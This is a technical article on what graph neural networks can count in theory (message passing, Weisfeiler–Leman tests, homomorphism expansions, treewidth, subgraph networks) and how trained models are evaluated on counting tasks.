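# Subgraph counting by graph neural networks, in theory and in trained models

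## What does it mean for a graph neural network to count subgraphs?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, and a graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. Chemists use them to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other researchers apply them to social networks and combinatorial problems. Counting subgraphs means finding how many times a small graph (the pattern) occurs inside a larger one, such as the number of triangles among a group of friends or six-atom rings in a molecule.

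Theorists have proved that some kinds of graph neural network can count particular patterns and that others cannot. These theorems concern expressive power, the set of functions a network can compute with some choice of weights. They don't establish whether training on examples finds weights that count the pattern.

Subgraph counting matters most in chemistry. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, point out that certain groups of atoms, called functional groups, indicate a molecule's properties. Similarly, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs*, note that rings affect a compound's stability. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), expressive power is the bottleneck for predicting molecular properties that depend on counting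 rings, but not for many tasks that classify single nodes.

Counting triangles does not require a neural network. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary algorithms count any pattern of fixed size in polynomial time. This is convenient for researchers, who can always compute the correct count and check a network's prediction against it.

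### Two ways to count a pattern

Suppose a graph consists of a triangle with nodes a, b and c, and a fourth node d joined to c. It contains five 2-edge stars, where a 2-edge star is a centre node joined to two others. One is centred on a, one on b, and three on c, since c has three neighbours and any two of them form a star with it. None is centred on d, which has only one neighbour.

The *subgraph count* is five. A subgraph consists of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them, so the star centred on a counts even though its outer nodes, b and c, also share an edge. An *induced* subgraph has to keep every edge that the graph has between the chosen nodes. This excludes the three stars inside the triangle and leaves only a–c–d and b–c–d, so the *induced count* is two.

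Every triangle contains three 2-edge stars that are not induced, so in any graph the subgraph count of these stars equals the induced count plus three times the number of triangles (here 5 = 2 + 3 × 1). The two counts always agree for triangles, because a triangle's three nodes are already all joined. Chen and colleagues write $C_S(G,P)$ for the subgraph count of a pattern $P$ in a graph $G$ and $C_I(G,P)$ for the induced count. A network may be able to compute one count but not the other.

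One can also count patterns node by node. Nodes a, b and c each lie in one triangle and d lies in none. Adding these counts and dividing by three gives the number of triangles in the whole graph. Huang and colleagues observe that node-level counting is harder, because a network that can do it can also count for the whole graph, but the reverse does not hold.

### Message passing and colour refinement

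The most common graph neural networks are message-passing networks. They store a vector for every node, and each layer computes a new vector for a node from its old one and those of its neighbours. Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector of node $v$ after $t$ layers and $N(v)$ for the set of its neighbours. Then

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U_t\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_u^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

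The message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$ are usually small neural networks with the same weights at every node, and training adjusts those weights. After the last layer, $T$, a readout $R$ combines all the node vectors into one prediction for the graph:

$$\hat{y} = R\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(T)} : v \in V\}\!\}\big).$$

The double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeated elements. If the nodes carry no labels, they all start with the same vector, such as the number 1. The widely used architectures GIN, GCN and GraphSAGE are all of this type and differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours' vectors.

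Such a network can count 2-edge stars. Let the first layer compute each node's degree $d_v$, its number of neighbours, by adding up a 1 from each. Let the second layer add up the neighbours' degrees, and let the readout compute

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)} d_u - d_v\Big) = \sum_v \frac{d_v(d_v-1)}{2}.$$

In the four-node example, the sums of the neighbours' degrees are 5, 5, 5 and 3, which total 18. The nodes' own degrees total 8, and half the difference is 5, the correct count.

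To find out what message passing cannot do, theorists compare it with colour refinement, a much older procedure for testing whether two graphs are the same up to a renaming of their nodes. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, defines it as follows. Every node starts with a colour that encodes its label, or with one common colour if there are no labels. In each round the new colour of a node is its old colour together with the multiset of its neighbours' old colours:

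$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{(t)}(w) : w \in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

The rounds continue until no colour class splits. In the four-node example, the first round gives one colour to a and b, which have two neighbours each, another to c and a third to d. Later rounds split nothing because a and b are interchangeable. Researchers also call the procedure 1-WL, after Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman.

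Message passing resembles colour refinement, and in 2019 Morris and colleagues and, independently, Xu and colleagues proved that if two nodes have the same colour after $d$ rounds, every message-passing network with $d$ layers gives them the same vector. Grohe proves this by induction. At the start, equal colours mean equal labels and hence equal vectors. Suppose that equal colours after $t$ rounds imply equal vectors after $t$ layers, and take two nodes with the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. By the definition of the colours, they had the same colour a round earlier, and their neighbours' colours matched one for one. So their own vectors match after $t$ layers, and so do their neighbours'. The next layer applies the same functions to the same inputs, so it gives both nodes the same vector. This holds whatever functions the layers use, so the vector a $d$-layer network gives a node depends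 only on the node's colour after $d$ rounds.

### Two triangles and a hexagon

One graph consists of two separate triangles, and another is a single cycle of length six. Both have six unlabelled nodes, each with exactly two neighbours. Colour refinement starts by giving every node the same colour. Since every node then has two neighbours of that colour, the nodes are never split into different colours.

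The same thing happens inside a network. If all nodes start with the vector $x_0$, then after one layer every node in both graphs has the vector $x_1 = U_0(x_0,\, 2M_0(x_0,x_0))$, and each later layer again produces one common vector. The readout receives six copies of $x_T$ for each graph, so it returns the same number $y$ for both. But the first graph has two triangles and the second has none. The two errors $|y-2|$ and $|y|$ add up to at least 2, so the larger error is smallest when $y = 1$, which is wrong by one triangle on each graph. Extra layers, wider vectors and more training data cannot lower this minimum.

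Both graphs contain six 2-edge stars as subgraphs, so the same output can be correct for both. The induced counts are zero and six, however, so the network cannot count induced 2-edge stars either. Huang and colleagues extend the example by comparing two separate $L$-cycles with one cycle of length $2L$, and conclude that message-passing networks cannot count cycles of any length $L$.

The argument requires every node to start with the same vector. Grohe notes that if nodes start with random numbers instead, message-passing networks can express every function of a graph that does not depend on how its nodes are named. Another way around this limitation is to change what the network stores, for example by keeping vectors for pairs or triples of nodes, which takes more computation.

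### The standard definition, and what it leaves out

Chen and colleagues turned examples like this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a family of functions on graphs, such as everything that message-passing networks can compute, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be a class of graphs. Then $\mathcal{F}$ can perform subgraph counting of a pattern $P$ on $\mathcal{G}$ if, for any two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ in $\mathcal{G}$ with $C_S(G_1,P) \neq C_S(G_2,P)$, some $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ has $f(G_1) \neq f(G_2)$. The definition for induced counts is the same with $C_I$ in place of $C_S$. By this definition, message-passing networks cannot count triangles, because the triangles and the hexagon have different triangle counts but every message-passing network gives them the same output.

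A positive result under this definition is weaker than the word "count" suggests. The two outputs only have to differ, so a network could output 0.30 for a graph with no triangles and 0.31 for a graph with fifty. The function $f$ may also differ for each pair of graphs. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, object to separation tests for this reason, since in practice people use one fixed network on a whole distribution of graphs.

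One pair of graphs is enough to prove that a family of networks cannot count a pattern, if the graphs contain the pattern a different number of times and no network in the family can tell them apart. Such pairs may be rare in real data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes the worst case and cannot predict average performance, and they mention an older result that colour refinement separates almost all pairs of different graphs. A network that provably cannot count triangles may therefore still predict triangle counts fairly well on typical graphs.

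### Four claims behind "this network can count"

When someone writes that a kind of network counts a pattern, they may mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

1. The family separates the graphs: whenever two graphs have different counts, some network in the family gives them different outputs.
2. One fixed network computes the count, as closely as one likes, on a bounded set of graphs.
3. Training finds such a network, and it is right on new graphs of the same sort as the training graphs.
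4. The trained network stays right on out-of-distribution graphs, meaning graphs drawn differently from the training set, such as larger or denser ones.

Chen and colleagues show that separation does give a single counting network if the set of graphs is finite. They choose a function that separates each pair of graphs with different counts, run all of these functions side by side, and feed the list of outputs into an ordinary feed-forward network. Two graphs that produce the same list must have the same count, so the count is a function of the list, and a feed-forward network can approximate any function on a finite set of points. If the separating functions are message-passing networks, the combination is one too, because several of them side by side amount to one wider network. The combined network can be very large, since the argument may in the worst case need a separate function for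 each pair, and the 12,346 different graphs on eight nodes form about 76 million pairs.

The implication can fail on an unbounded set of graphs. Vasileiou and colleagues compare two families of spectral network, whose layers apply a function to the eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes share an edge). One family allows any continuous function and the other only polynomials, yet both separate exactly the same graphs as colour refinement does. They test these networks on complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other. The complete graph on $n+1$ nodes has $n$ as an eigenvalue, so an $L$-layer network that uses the sine function can output $(\sin n)^L$, which keeps oscillating as $n$ grows. For large $n$, the output of a polynomial network with the usual ReLU units follows a single polynomial in $n$, which either stays constant or diverges, so it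 differs from the sine network's output by a fixed margin on some graph. If all the eigenvalues lie below a common bound, the polynomial networks can approximate the others.

Colour refinement raises the same issue of size. Message-passing networks are bounded by it and can also match it, but Grohe proves the match only for graphs up to a chosen number of nodes. The construction gives each colour its own decimal place, say 0.1 for red, 0.01 for blue and 0.001 for green. A node whose neighbours' numbers add up to 0.213 has two red neighbours, one blue and three green, so the sum preserves the whole multiset. But ten blue neighbours add up to 0.1, the same as one red, so larger counts need a larger base and hence a different network. Grohe and *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) both use the logicians' term "non-uniform" for this match between message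 passing and colour refinement. The numbers in this construction can also need exponentially many bits, although Grohe points to a more compact one by Morris and colleagues.

None of this involves training. The survey *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes expressivity as what a network's propagation can distinguish "independently of optimization", and Chen and colleagues list among the limits of their theory that it does not cover optimisation or generalisation. Gradient descent may never come near the weights that a proof constructs. Campi and colleagues start from the fact that a trained model is not guaranteed to be as powerful as its architecture allows.

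A network that counts correctly on all its training graphs may still fail on other graphs. For the 2-edge star, the two-layer network above uses only sums and is exact on graphs of every size. A different network could compute the degree $d$ in one layer and use a ReLU network to learn $d(d-1)/2$ from examples. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so beyond some degree the learned function grows linearly while the true count grows quadratically. On graphs with small degrees the two networks can agree almost perfectly, so tests on such graphs would not reveal which one training had produced.

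### How researchers measure the error

Most experiments treat counting as regression: the network outputs a real number $\hat{y}_i$ for graph (or node) $i$, and the researchers compare it with the true count $y_i$. The mean absolute error over $m$ test cases is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

An error of 3 in a triangle count is large if graphs have about five triangles each and small if they have thousands, so researchers usually divide the error by the spread of the true counts. Huang and colleagues divide the mean absolute error by the standard deviation of the counts, while Chen and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the variance. A model that always predicts the average count scores about 1 on the squared measure and at most 1 on the absolute measure, or about 0.8 if the counts are normally distributed. The measures differ much more at small values,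 where a score of 0.01 means a typical error of a tenth of a standard deviation on the squared measure but a hundredth on the absolute one. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which measure each paper uses.

The triangles and the hexagon can serve as a test set of two graphs. Their triangle counts are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best any message-passing network can do is output 1 for both, which scores 1 by either measure, no better than a constant guess.

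Counts are whole numbers, which allows a stricter test. Campi and colleagues accept a prediction as correct only if it rounds to the true count, that is, if $\lfloor f(G) + \tfrac{1}{2} \rfloor = C(G)$. A low normalised error does not ensure this. Huang and colleagues highlight normalised errors below 0.01 on their synthetic graphs and below 0.001 on molecules. If the true counts have a standard deviation of 2, a normalised error of 0.01 means that predictions are off by 0.02 on average, and nearly all of them will round correctly. If the standard deviation is 50, the same error means that they are off by 0.5 on average, and many will round to the wrong number.

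Dividing by the standard deviation also causes problems when the test graphs change. Larger or denser graphs usually have more triangles and a wider spread of counts, so if researchers recompute the standard deviation on the new graphs, a network's normalised error can stay the same while the number of triangles it misses grows many times over.

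## Which subgraphs can each kind of network count in principle?

Message-passing networks can count very few patterns. Chen and colleagues prove that these networks cannot compute the induced count of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. The networks can, however, compute the subgraph counts of stars of every size. Arvind and colleagues had already shown that the only other unlabeled pattern whose subgraph count they can compute is a pair of disjoint edges.

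The proof for induced counts generalises the example of the two triangles and the hexagon. It starts with two copies of a connected pattern in which two nodes, 1 and 2, have no edge between them. The corresponding nodes in the second copy are 1′ and 2′. Adding the edges 1–2 and 1′–2′ gives a graph $G_1$ with two separate pieces. Adding 1–2′ and 1′–2 instead gives a connected graph $G_2$.

Colour refinement cannot distinguish $G_1$ from $G_2$. By symmetry, a node and its twin in the other copy always have the same colour, so node 1 gets the same new colour whether its extra neighbour is 2 or 2′. But the induced counts differ. In $G_1$, a connected set with as many nodes as the pattern must be one of the two pieces, and each piece has one edge too many, so the count is zero. In $G_2$, both copies are still induced subgraphs, so the count is at least two. If the pattern is the 2-edge star, $G_1$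 is the pair of triangles and $G_2$ is the hexagon.

The remaining patterns are cliques, in which every two nodes share an edge. For these, Chen and colleagues start from the clique with one edge missing, so $G_1$ is a pair of complete cliques and $G_2$ contains none.

Stars are countable because a node's degree determines how many stars are centred on it. The two-layer network for 2-edge stars sums $d_v(d_v-1)/2$, the number of pairs of neighbours, over all nodes. For stars with $s$ edges, each node contributes $\binom{d_v}{s}$ instead. The number of pairs of disjoint edges in a graph with $m$ edges is $m(m-1)/2$ minus the number of 2-edge stars, because two edges that share a node form a 2-edge star.

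All this relies on a network that adds up the messages from a node's neighbours. If it averages them and the graph has no labels, every node with at least one neighbour averages identical messages, so the result doesn't depend on the node's degree. In *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin (2026) study when averaging networks can still check polynomial relations between numbers of neighbours, such as whether the square of the number of red neighbours exceeds the number of blue ones. Their results assume that one node in the graph carries a special mark. For relations like this one, they also assume either a regular graph or some sum or maximum aggregation in the network. For relations between the numbers of nodes of each colour in the whole graph, the mark is enough. None of these results concern counts of larger patterns.

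### Counting homomorphisms first

To answer the question for all patterns at once, theorists first count homomorphisms rather than subgraphs. A homomorphism from a pattern $F$ to a graph $G$ maps each node of $F$ to a node of $G$ so that every edge of $F$ maps to an edge of $G$. Two nodes of $F$ may map to the same node if no edge joins them. The number of homomorphisms, $\hom(F,G)$, is $2m$ for a single edge, since it can map to each edge of $G$ in two directions. For the 2-edge star it is $\sum_v d_v^2$, since once the centre maps to $v$, each outer node can map to any of the $d_v$ neighbours of $v$, and both can map to the same one.

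A homomorphism from the 4-cycle is a closed walk of four steps, that is, a route along edges that ends where it began. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of $A^4$ in row $u$ and column $v$ is the number of four-step walks from $u$ to $v$, so the number of closed walks is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The walk can cover three different shapes:

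- a 4-cycle, in 8 ways, since it can start at any of four nodes and go in either direction;
- a 2-edge star, in 4 ways, two of them starting at the centre and one at each outer node;
- a single edge, in 2 ways, going back and forth from either end.

This gives

$$\operatorname{trace}(A^4) = 8\,(\text{4-cycles}) + 4\,(\text{2-edge stars}) + 2\,(\text{edges}).$$

For the triangle with a fourth node attached, the trace is 28. The five stars and four edges account for $20 + 8 = 28$, which leaves nothing for 4-cycles, as it should. Writing the stars and edges as homomorphism counts too, one gets

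$$\text{4-cycles} = \tfrac18\hom(\text{4-cycle}) - \tfrac14\hom(\text{2-edge star}) + \tfrac18\hom(\text{edge}).$$

Every subgraph count has an expansion like this. The graphs in it are the pattern itself and everything one can make from it by merging nodes that share no edge, and none of the coefficients is zero. Jin, Bronstein and colleagues (2024), in *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks*, work out the 5-cycle. Merging two of its nodes gives a triangle with a tail, and merging the end of the tail into the triangle gives a plain triangle, so

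$$\text{5-cycles} = \tfrac{1}{10}\hom(\text{5-cycle}) - \tfrac12\hom(\text{tailed triangle}) + \tfrac12\hom(\text{triangle}).$$

Message passing can compute the homomorphism count of any tree. Choose a root for the tree $T$, let $T_1,\dots,T_s$ be the branches that hang from the root, and let $h_T(v)$ be the number of homomorphisms that send the root to $v$. Then

$$h_T(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{s}\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} h_{T_i}(u).$$

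Each factor is a sum over the neighbours of $v$, so each level of the tree takes one layer, and the readout adds up $h_T(v)$ over all nodes. A pattern with a cycle has no such recursion, because the walk must return to its starting node and the messages don't record which node that was. Dell, Grohe and Rattan proved in 2018 that colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms to both.

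One can test whether message passing can count a pattern by merging the pattern's nodes. The 2-edge star merges only into an edge, which is a tree, so message passing can count it. Merging the two ends of a path with three edges gives a triangle, which is not a tree, so message passing cannot count such paths.

### Treewidth and the general rule

Networks that go beyond message passing are usually designed to match the power of some higher test in the $k$-WL family, which colours $k$-tuples of nodes instead of single nodes. A tuple's starting colour records which of its nodes coincide and which share an edge. In each round, its new colour combines its old colour with the colours of all tuples formed by replacing one of its nodes with any node in the graph.

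Papers number these tests in two ways. For a pair $(u,v)$, the "folklore" version records the colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ together for every third node $w$, while the ordinary version collects them in two separate multisets. Keeping the colours together gives folklore $k$-WL the same power as ordinary $(k+1)$-WL. The numbers below follow the ordinary version, in which 1-WL and 2-WL are equally strong and 3-WL is stronger.

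The level of test needed depends on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. To define it, one covers the graph with overlapping sets of nodes, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every edge must lie inside some bag, and the bags containing any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. A tree has treewidth 1, with one bag for each edge. A cycle has treewidth 2, because node $a$ can stay in every bag while the other two nodes move along the cycle: $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,c,d\}$, $\{a,d,e\}$ and so on. A clique with $k$ nodes has treewidth $k-1$, because some bag must contain all of them.

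*On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters* (Lanzinger and Barceló, 2023) proves that, for $k \ge 2$, $k$-WL can count a pattern if and only if every graph in the pattern's homomorphism expansion has treewidth at most $k-1$. This extends work by Neuen on graphs without labels. For example, 3-WL can count 4-cycles because their expansion consists of a cycle and two trees, all of treewidth at most 2.

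For the "if" half, two graphs that $k$-WL cannot separate have equal homomorphism counts for every pattern of treewidth at most $k-1$, so their sums are equal. The "only if" half requires showing that differences between the two graphs in the high-treewidth terms cannot cancel in the sum. Any two graphs $G$ and $K$ have a product $G\times K$ with $\hom(F,G\times K)=\hom(F,G)\hom(F,K)$ for every $F$, and if $k$-WL cannot separate $G$ from $H$, it cannot separate $G\times K$ from $H\times K$. So if the sums agreed on every inseparable pair, they would still agree after multiplying each term by $\hom(F,K)$, for any $K$. Varying $K$ gives enough equations to force each term to agree separately. But Neuen showed that for any $F$ of treewidth $k$ or more, some inseparable pair has different values of $\hom(F,\cdot)$.

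The rule explains why 3-WL can count cycles of length up to 7 but not 8. The smallest graph of treewidth 3 is the 4-clique, and an 8-cycle, but not a 7-cycle, can be turned into it by merging nodes. The merged cycle is a closed walk that uses all six edges of the clique. It enters and leaves each node equally often, but each node has three edges, so the walk must repeat at least two edges and take at least eight steps. Other graphs of treewidth 3 require at least as many steps. Chen and colleagues note that before the general rule, Fürer had to count 8-cycles by computer to establish the limit. For paths, the limit is seven nodes.

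$k$-WL can compute the induced counts of patterns with at most $k$ nodes and no others. This is because the expansion of the induced count of a $k$-node pattern also contains the graphs made by adding edges to it, up to the full $k$-clique, which has treewidth $k-1$. Chen and colleagues had already proved that $k$-WL can compute the induced counts of patterns with at most $k$ nodes, which is immediate because a $k$-tuple's starting colour describes the subgraph on its nodes. They had left open whether it could do so for any larger patterns.

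The 4-cycle shows how the two kinds of count come apart. Write "diamond" for the 4-clique with one edge missing. Then

$$\text{induced 4-cycles} = \text{4-cycles} - \text{diamonds} + 3\,(\text{4-cliques}),$$

where the right-hand side uses subgraph counts. 3-WL can count 4-cycles and diamonds as subgraphs, but it cannot count 4-cliques, so the induced count is out of its reach.

Lanzinger and Barceló also prove that whenever $k$-WL can separate all pairs of graphs with different counts of a pattern, a fixed function turns each tuple's final colour into a number, and these numbers sum over all tuples to the exact count. They warn that the graph pairs behind the negative results are complicated and need not resemble graphs found in practice. On sets of graphs that contain no such pair, message passing can count more patterns than the rule allows.

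### Multiplying matrices

PPGN, which Maron and colleagues introduced in 2019, matches 3-WL in its ability to distinguish graphs. It stores a vector for every ordered pair of nodes, which gives a stack of $n\times n$ matrices for a graph with $n$ nodes. Each layer multiplies matrices from the stack and applies a small neural network to each pair's vector. Matrix multiplication combines the entries for $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ over all nodes $w$, as the folklore test does.

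To count triangles, multiply $A$ by $A$. The entry $(A^2)_{uv}$ is the number of common neighbours of $u$ and $v$. Keep the entries where $u$ and $v$ share an edge and set the others to zero. Each remaining entry is the number of triangles on that edge, and the sum over all entries includes each triangle six times, once for each ordered pair of its nodes:

$$\text{triangles} = \frac16\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}\,(A^2)_{uv}.$$

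On the two triangles, each of the twelve ordered pairs of nodes that share an edge has one common neighbour, so the sum is 12 and the count is $12/6 = 2$. On the hexagon, neighbouring nodes have no common neighbours, so the sum is 0.

For 4-cycles, take two nodes $u$ and $v$ with $c$ common neighbours. Any two of these neighbours complete a 4-cycle with $u$ and $v$ at opposite corners, so the pair accounts for $c(c-1)/2$ cycles. Summing over unordered pairs counts each 4-cycle twice, once for each pair of opposite corners, so the total must be halved. Dropping pairs $u,v$ that share an edge is not enough to restrict the sum to induced 4-cycles, because two of the common neighbours may also share an edge, and the entry for $(u,v)$ holds only the number of common neighbours.

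### Marking nodes

Subgraph networks run message passing on several copies of the graph. The simplest version has one copy per node, with that node marked. If the marked node $v$ starts with the value 1 and all other nodes with 0, and every node replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values in each round, then after $t$ rounds each node $u$ holds the number of $t$-step walks from $v$ to $u$. After three rounds, the value at $v$ is the number of closed three-step walks from $v$, which is twice the number of triangles through $v$. Summing this value over all copies and dividing by 6 gives the number of triangles in the graph.

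After four rounds, the value at $v$ also includes walks that don't go round a 4-cycle, but the network can subtract them. There are $d_v^2$ walks that return to $v$ halfway, and each neighbour $x$ of $v$ adds $d_x-1$ walks that go out to $x$, on to another node, and straight back:

$$\text{4-cycles through } v = \tfrac12\Big((A^4)_{vv} - d_v^2 - \sum_{x\in N(v)}(d_x-1)\Big).$$

This method fails at five steps, because a walk can go from $v$ to a neighbour $x$, round a triangle that does not contain $v$, and back to $v$. To subtract these walks, the network would need the number of triangles at $x$, which it cannot count because $x$ has no mark in this copy. Huang and colleagues prove that networks with one mark cannot count cycles longer than 4 at each node. This refuted an earlier claim that such networks could count cycles of any length, which rested on a confusion between walks and paths.

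Whole-graph counts are easier because the network can use whichever marked copy suits each term of the expansion. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one mark determines $\hom(F,G)$ exactly when deleting some single node turns $F$ into a forest (one or more separate trees). For the tailed triangle, deleting a corner of the triangle is enough. The paper also proves that each architecture it studies can count a pattern if and only if all the pattern's merged graphs belong to that architecture's family. As a result, networks with one mark can count cycles up to length 7 in the whole graph, although they can count only 3-cycles and 4-cycles at each node. They cannot count 8-cycles because an 8-cycle can merge into two triangles joined by an edge, and deleting one node cannot break both triangles.

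I²-GNN adds a second mark. It makes one copy for every node $i$ and every neighbour $j$ of $i$, and marks $i$ and $j$ differently. Fixing the first edge of a path reduces counting paths of length $L$ from $i$ to counting paths of length $L-1$ from $j$. This argument alone is enough for 5-cycles, and Huang and colleagues use a longer one to show that I²-GNN can count all cycles up to length 6 at each node. They also show that it can count all connected patterns with three or four nodes, including the 4-clique, which 3-WL cannot count. Two rounds of messages are enough to count 4-cliques. The first round flags every node adjacent to both $i$ and $j$. The second counts the flagged neighbours of each flagged node, and half the total is the number of 4-cliques that contain the edge $i$–$j$. Summing over all ordered pairs $(i, j)$ and dividing by 12 gives the number in the graph.

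The 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph illustrate the difference. The nodes of the rook's graph are the squares of a 4×4 chessboard, with an edge between any two squares in the same row or column. The Shrikhande graph also has 16 nodes. In both graphs, every node has six neighbours and every two nodes have exactly two common neighbours, and 3-WL cannot separate them. But the rook's graph has eight 4-cliques, one for each row and column, and the Shrikhande graph has none. The edges among a node's six neighbours form two triangles in the rook's graph and a hexagon in the Shrikhande graph. Message passing cannot tell two triangles from a hexagon, so marking one node is not enough to separate the graphs, but marking a second node is.

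I²-GNN can also compute the induced counts of connected 4-node patterns for the whole graph, because each induced count is a fixed combination of subgraph counts of connected 4-node patterns, as in the formula for the 4-cycle.

*Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (Tahmasebi, Lim and Jegelka, 2020) extends the idea with recursion. For each node $v$, its network extracts a neighbourhood, deletes $v$, flags the nodes that were adjacent to $v$, and applies the same procedure to what remains. With $k-1$ levels of recursion and large enough neighbourhoods, it can count any connected pattern with $k$ nodes, as a subgraph or as an induced subgraph. Chen and colleagues propose Local Relational Pooling (LRP), which feeds small neighbourhoods into an ordinary neural network in many node orders and averages the results, so the answer does not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

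The table lists what each kind of network can count on graphs without labels. All of these networks can also count stars of any size as subgraphs.

| Network | Cycles as subgraphs, whole graph | Cycles as subgraphs, at each node | Induced counts of connected patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing with sums (e.g. GIN) | none | none | none with 3 or more nodes |
| Subgraph network, one mark | lengths 3 to 7 | lengths 3 and 4 | 3 nodes, none with 4 or more |
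| PPGN (equal to 3-WL) | lengths 3 to 7 | lengths 3 to 7 | 3 nodes, none with 4 or more |
| I²-GNN, two marks | at least lengths 3 to 7 | at least lengths 3 to 6 | 3 and 4 nodes, none with 5 or more |
| Network equal to $k$-WL | if all merged graphs have treewidth at most $k-1$ | same rule for the whole-graph count only | up to $k$ nodes, none larger |
| Recursive pooling, $k-1$ levels | up to length $k$ | not covered by the theorem | up to $k$ nodes |

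### Computing cost and depth

Time and memory grow quickly with the order of the WL test. *Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks using Localization* (Kumar, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the time and memory for running the tests, which in the ordinary numbering are about $n^k\log n$ steps and $n^{k-1}$ stored colours for $k$-WL with $k$ fixed. On a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, a message-passing layer sends 4,000 messages, two per edge. A subgraph network that marks each node in turn in its own copy of the whole graph sends 4 million. PPGN stores a million vectors and needs about a billion multiplications for one ordinary matrix product. A network that matches 4-WL in the folklore style stores a billion vectors.

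Marking nodes takes less computation because patterns are local. A 6-cycle through a node lies within three steps of it, so I²-GNN only needs to copy that neighbourhood, and its computation grows linearly with the number of nodes if degrees stay bounded. *An Efficient Subgraph GNN with Provable Substructure Counting Power* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a network marks $k$ nodes and runs a network as strong as $m$-WL on each resulting subgraph, with $m\ge2$, it can count every connected pattern with up to $m+k$ nodes, as $(m+k)$-WL can. The computation falls from about $n^{m+k}$ to $n^k s^m$, where $s$ is the number of nodes in the largest subgraph. For subgraphs of 20 nodes in a graph of 1,000, with $m=k=2$, this is a drop from a trillion to 400 million.

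Kumar and colleagues reduce the computation by also splitting up the pattern. A 4-clique containing a node $v$ consists of $v$ and a triangle among its neighbours, and a triangle containing $v$ consists of $v$ and an edge among its neighbours. They show that, with pieces like these, tests no stronger than 1-WL suffice for the induced counts of all 4-node patterns. The extra power comes from the extraction and bookkeeping around the test.

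Almost all these results assume that the test runs until its colours stop changing, while practical networks have only a few layers. Chen and colleagues prove that $T$ rounds of $k$-WL cannot compute the induced count of a path with $(k+1)2^T$ or more nodes. Two rounds of 3-WL, for example, cannot count induced paths with 16 or more nodes. The proof compares two separate cycles of $m$ nodes with one cycle of $2m$ nodes. Only the long cycle contains an induced path with $m$ nodes. If $m$ is at least $(k+1)2^T$, any $k$ nodes leave a gap of at least $2^T$ consecutive positions, and $T$ rounds are too few to detect which way the ends of the gap connect. The minimum path length in this result doubles with each round, so the result matters mainly for shallow networks and long patterns.

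### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work identifies which homomorphism counts other architectures can compute, including architectures that need less computation. *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Gai, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which every pair of nodes exchanges messages, labelled with information from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. These networks can compute homomorphism counts for trees in which each edge may be replaced by several paths with the same two ends. A 4-cycle, for example, is a single edge replaced by two paths. The networks can count all cycles up to length 7, and a single layer suffices up to length 6. The paper also proves that each additional layer adds expressive power, which settled an open question.

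*Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) describes a test, based on message passing between edges, that separates any two graphs with different homomorphism counts for some chordal graph of treewidth at most 2. A graph is chordal if every cycle longer than a triangle has a shortcut edge. The test can count triangles because no two nodes of a triangle can be merged, so the homomorphism count determines the number of triangles. The theorem gives no guarantee for 4-cycles, which are not chordal. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (2025) analyses networks that mark nodes in copies of the graph that already contain marked nodes. For a pattern with $d$ nodes and one designated root, $d-1$ nested marks are enough to compute its homomorphism counts.

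One can also compute the counts beforehand with an ordinary algorithm and add them to the network's input. Jin and colleagues show that it is better to supply every term of the expansion than the finished subgraph count, because the network can always recombine the terms and usually gains power beyond that, while the terms take no more effort to compute. Still, for any fixed list of patterns, *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* (2026) constructs two graphs that a network with that list cannot separate. For hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes, *The WidthWall* (2026) similarly ranks networks by the patterns they can count, using generalised hypertree width in place of treewidth.

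### What the positive theorems guarantee

As with colour refinement, the positive theorems establish that suitable weights exist, usually for graphs up to some bounded size. Lanzinger and Barceló's function for turning colours into numbers works on graphs of every size, but a network with fixed weights may match it only on a bounded set.

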